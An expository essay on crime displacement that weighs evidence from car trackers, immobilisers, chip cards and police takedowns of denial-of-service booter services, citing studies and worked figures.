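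Suppose a change prevents *P* attacks on the targets it protects and causes *M* extra attacks elsewhere. If each prevented attack would have done harm *h*₁ and each extra attack does harm *h*₂, then

net benefit = *P* × *h*₁ − *M* × *h*₂

If protection stops 100 burglaries at some shops and 30 more occur at other shops, the net reduction is 70 burglaries. If the burglars who moved also threaten staff, and each of those 30 burglaries does three times the harm, the benefit falls to the equivalent of preventing 10 of the original burglaries. *M* can also be negative, because protecting some targets may discourage attacks on the rest.

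### Trackers that thieves cannot see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994.

A hidden tracker doesn't make a thief less likely to choose that particular car, so any fall in theft benefits all drivers. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after the LoJack tracker arrived, and less in the rest of the state. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft a year for every three trackers. Rates of other crimes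 hardly changed, so the thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary.

Even five years after LoJack entered an area, only about 2% of cars had the device, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the research. Someone who steals a single car for a joyride would probably never take one with a tracker. But a professional who steals 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one car with the device, and its signal may lead police to the workshop where the gang strips cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

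An example shows why it matters that thieves can't see the trackers. Suppose a stolen car brings the thief 1,000, stealing it takes effort worth 300, and 2% of cars have trackers. Stealing a car with a tracker always ends in an arrest as bad as losing 40,000.

| | Value of stealing a car with a tracker | Value of stealing a car without one |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves can't tell which cars have trackers | −120 | −120 |
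| Thieves can tell | −40,300 | 700 |

A thief who can see which 2% of cars have trackers avoids them and steals from among the other 98%. When the trackers are hidden, every car carries the same small risk of disaster for the thief, who therefore steals none of them.

The American evidence has weaknesses. Crime was changing quickly in the years studied, and the cities that got LoJack were not chosen at random, because the company could enter a city only after reaching an agreement with its police. Those cities also had more theft to begin with, averaging about 18 stolen cars per 1,000 people compared with 12 across all the cities studied, and unusually high theft rates might have fallen anyway. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after LoJack arrived, but the trackers may not have caused all of that drop.

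*The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) gives a one-time price of $695 for a car tracker and cites an estimated benefit to other people of more than $1,300 a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, the buyer gets less than a tenth of the benefit, so drivers buy far too few trackers. Massachusetts requires insurers to offer discounts to owners who install such devices, which returns some of the benefit to the buyer.

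### Trackers that thieves know about

The same device had a different effect in Mexico. Under an exclusive agreement with the local LoJack company, Ford began installing free trackers in new cars of certain models in 2001, eventually covering four states. Ford dealers advertised which models had the trackers, so thieves could find out too.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to follow the theft of each model in each state:

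| | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with trackers, in the four states | 247 | −119 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 |

The programme nearly halved the risk for cars with trackers, but thefts in other states rose by about 18% of the number prevented. The increase was greatest in the nearest states, where the theft risk for these models more than doubled. This pattern suggests thieves were supplying a market for parts, since a customer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another model. On these figures, the programme prevented a net 97 thefts a year. Each theft that moved would have had to do more than five times as much harm as a prevented one to cancel that gain.

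Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. The usual method is to compare places that had the programme with places that didn't, but here the displaced thefts would have made the programme look more successful than it was. The risk fell by 48% in the four states and rose by 52% for the same models elsewhere, so that comparison would have shown a 66% reduction. The drawback of comparing cars with their own past is that anything else that changed when the programme began could look like an effect of the trackers.

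The 18% is also less certain than it looks, because it leaves out Ford's other models and all other makes. For those cars in the four states, the best estimate was 298 fewer thefts a year, but the plausible range runs from about 760 fewer to 165 more. That range includes an increase of 97, which would cancel the whole gain. An earlier version of the research, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used a different statistical model, counted extra thefts of other models in neighbouring states, and concluded that almost all the prevented thefts had moved.

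The protected models came to resemble the American arrangement more closely after the first year. Ford paid for that year of the tracking service, and only about 60% of owners renewed it. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had. Theft was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so covering every car seems to have reduced theft only a little more than covering an unknown 60% of them.

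### Compulsory immobilisers

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right electronic key, which prevents hot-wiring. A 1995 European Union directive required one in every new car from October 1998. Immobilisers are invisible from outside, but thieves can often guess which cars have them, because Dutch number plates show a car's age and the Peugeot 205, for example, never came with one as standard.

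In *The engine immobiliser*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2016) estimate that the device reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40%, after allowing for thefts that moved to cars without it. Preventing one theft meant installing it in 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700. Their working version, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), cites estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a car theft.

The working version covers 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made immobilisers standard in different years, which helped separate the device's effect from those of a car's age and the general crime trend. The paper reports a 72% fall in theft for cars with immobilisers, a 26% rise for older cars, and a net reduction of 46%.

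Those percentages are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, and converting them exactly gives smaller effects. Thieves stole cars with immobilisers about 51% less often than cars without them, but part of that gap arose because thefts of the older cars without them rose by about 30%. The protected cars' risk of theft was about 37% lower than the risk before immobilisers became standard.

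The fall and the rise also apply to different numbers of cars. If all cars had started with the same risk, these figures would mean 17% more thefts in total when a fifth of cars had immobilisers, and 30% fewer when nine in ten did. The estimated rise for older cars is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from almost zero to 67%, so it doesn't establish that total theft rose at first. The case for a large net reduction is stronger for the later years, when few unprotected cars were left.

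The benefit also looks smaller when thefts are weighted by harm, because the value of stolen cars probably fell by less than their number. The device cut theft by about half for the cheapest cars but by only an estimated 15% for executive models, where the true effect could easily have been zero. Joyriders gave up more readily than professionals, who could steal the key or take the car away on a lorry. After about ten years, thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

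The United States never required immobilisers, but most manufacturers eventually installed them. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of cars with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group. As in Mexico, this comparison overstates the benefit if thieves switched to the matched cars. However, the overall rate of vehicle theft also fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, which could not have happened if thieves had replaced each protected car with an unprotected one.

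### Why displacement is often partial

Thieves differ in skill and motivation, so a measure that only inconveniences a professional can make an amateur quit. Cook and MacDonald point out that juveniles' share of US arrests for car theft fell from 44% in 1994 to 25% in 2006, while their share of arrests for other property crimes fell by less. Changing targets also takes effort, and a gang that has to steal older and cheaper cars earns less from each one.

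How much theft moves depends partly on how many easy targets remain. In 1961 Germany required steering locks on all cars, including those already on the road, and theft dropped sharply. The United States required them only on new cars, starting in 1969, and any effect was too gradual to separate from other trends. Later, when American manufacturers had to mark the main parts of high-theft models with identification numbers, theft shifted from new, marked cars to older ones, by as much as 20% at first and less as the marked cars aged. These are simple comparisons over time, so other factors may explain part of the changes in theft, but they fit the Dutch evidence.

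Protection can also stop attacks at one spot without helping anyone nearby. After a terrorist attack, police in Buenos Aires stood guard around the clock outside certain buildings. *Do Police Reduce Crime* re-examines the original study of how these guards affected car theft. That study found a large reduction on the guarded blocks but described the effect as local. Thieves could easily see and avoid the guards, unlike the hidden trackers.

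### Chip cards and online fraud

The magnetic stripe on an older payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card much harder to use in a shop with a chip reader. But chips don't stop anyone from typing a stolen card number into a website, so criminals had an obvious alternative when chip cards were introduced.

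In October 2015, American card networks also changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. Previously, the card's issuing bank usually bore the loss. Under the new "liability shift", the shop bore it if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card and the shop couldn't read chips. This gave shops a reason to buy chip readers, much as liability for neighbours' losses gives an airline a reason to screen bags.

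Federal Reserve figures show what happened over the following year:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud in person, much of it with counterfeit cards | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Card fraud at a distance, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, so total losses increased. Online shopping was growing quickly and online fraud would probably have grown without the chips, so the higher total is not evidence that they made things worse. If online fraud would have grown by 20% anyway, the remaining increase is $0.49 billion, or 64% of the fall in in-person fraud. If it would have grown by 34%, none of the increase was fraud that moved from shops. We can't tell which figure is closer because the whole country switched to chips at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

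Europe adopted chips earlier, and most of its remaining card fraud is also remote. The European Central Bank put card fraud at €1.53 billion in 2021, of which 84% involved payments made without presenting the card. Remote fraud fell that year as new EU rules required a second check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, for many online payments. Criminals can respond by persuading customers to transfer the money themselves, and this shift would appear as a drop in fraud in statistics that cover only cards.

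### Takedowns of attack services

The police have also tried shutting down businesses that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. These businesses, known as "booters", sell subscriptions, often for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people trying to disconnect opponents from online games.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured attacks with decoy servers that booters unknowingly used and with the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They looked for weeks with fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation that began in December 2022 and seized the websites of about half of the booters then active.

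| Action | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | significant | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | about a third | at least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | at most about six weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | minimal | |

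Neither method records every attack, and some of the attacks they do record have nothing to do with booters. There is also no unaffected region to compare against. The police prefer to act just before Christmas, when attacks normally rise, so the estimates depend on predicting that rise correctly. Still, several independent datasets show attacks falling at the same times. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used traffic records from internet providers and a major exchange point, also found only a temporary fall after the 2018 operation.

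Booters recovered quickly because their operators could register a new web address after the old one was seized. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, as did all those seized in May 2023, typically within two days. Visits to the new addresses were 80% to 90% lower than to the old ones, yet the number of attacks worldwide soon recovered. Many customers had probably moved to rival services, although the visitor figures can't establish this.

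A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents about 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, or 3.5% of a year's total. A study that stopped after the first month would have reported a reduction of nearly a third. To keep attacks 30% lower all year, the police would have to run the operation eight or nine times with the same effect each time, which the May 2023 result makes doubtful.

Discouraging customers may have a longer-lasting effect than removing suppliers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. In the later operation, the agency set up fake booters that showed a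 warning to anyone who registered. Like a hidden tracker, a fake booter can deter people from using services the police have never touched, because it gives them a reason to distrust real booters. Discussions on forums and chat channels suggest that users felt less safe and that some operators left the business, but people who talk about quitting may not do so.

Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024 and identified 300 users for further action. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), a blog post by the researchers behind the 2025 study, argues that the aim should be to keep the market unstable, and that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers. Whether that would reduce the total harm depends on whom the remaining customers attack, since a thousand interrupted games may matter less than one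 hospital losing its connection.
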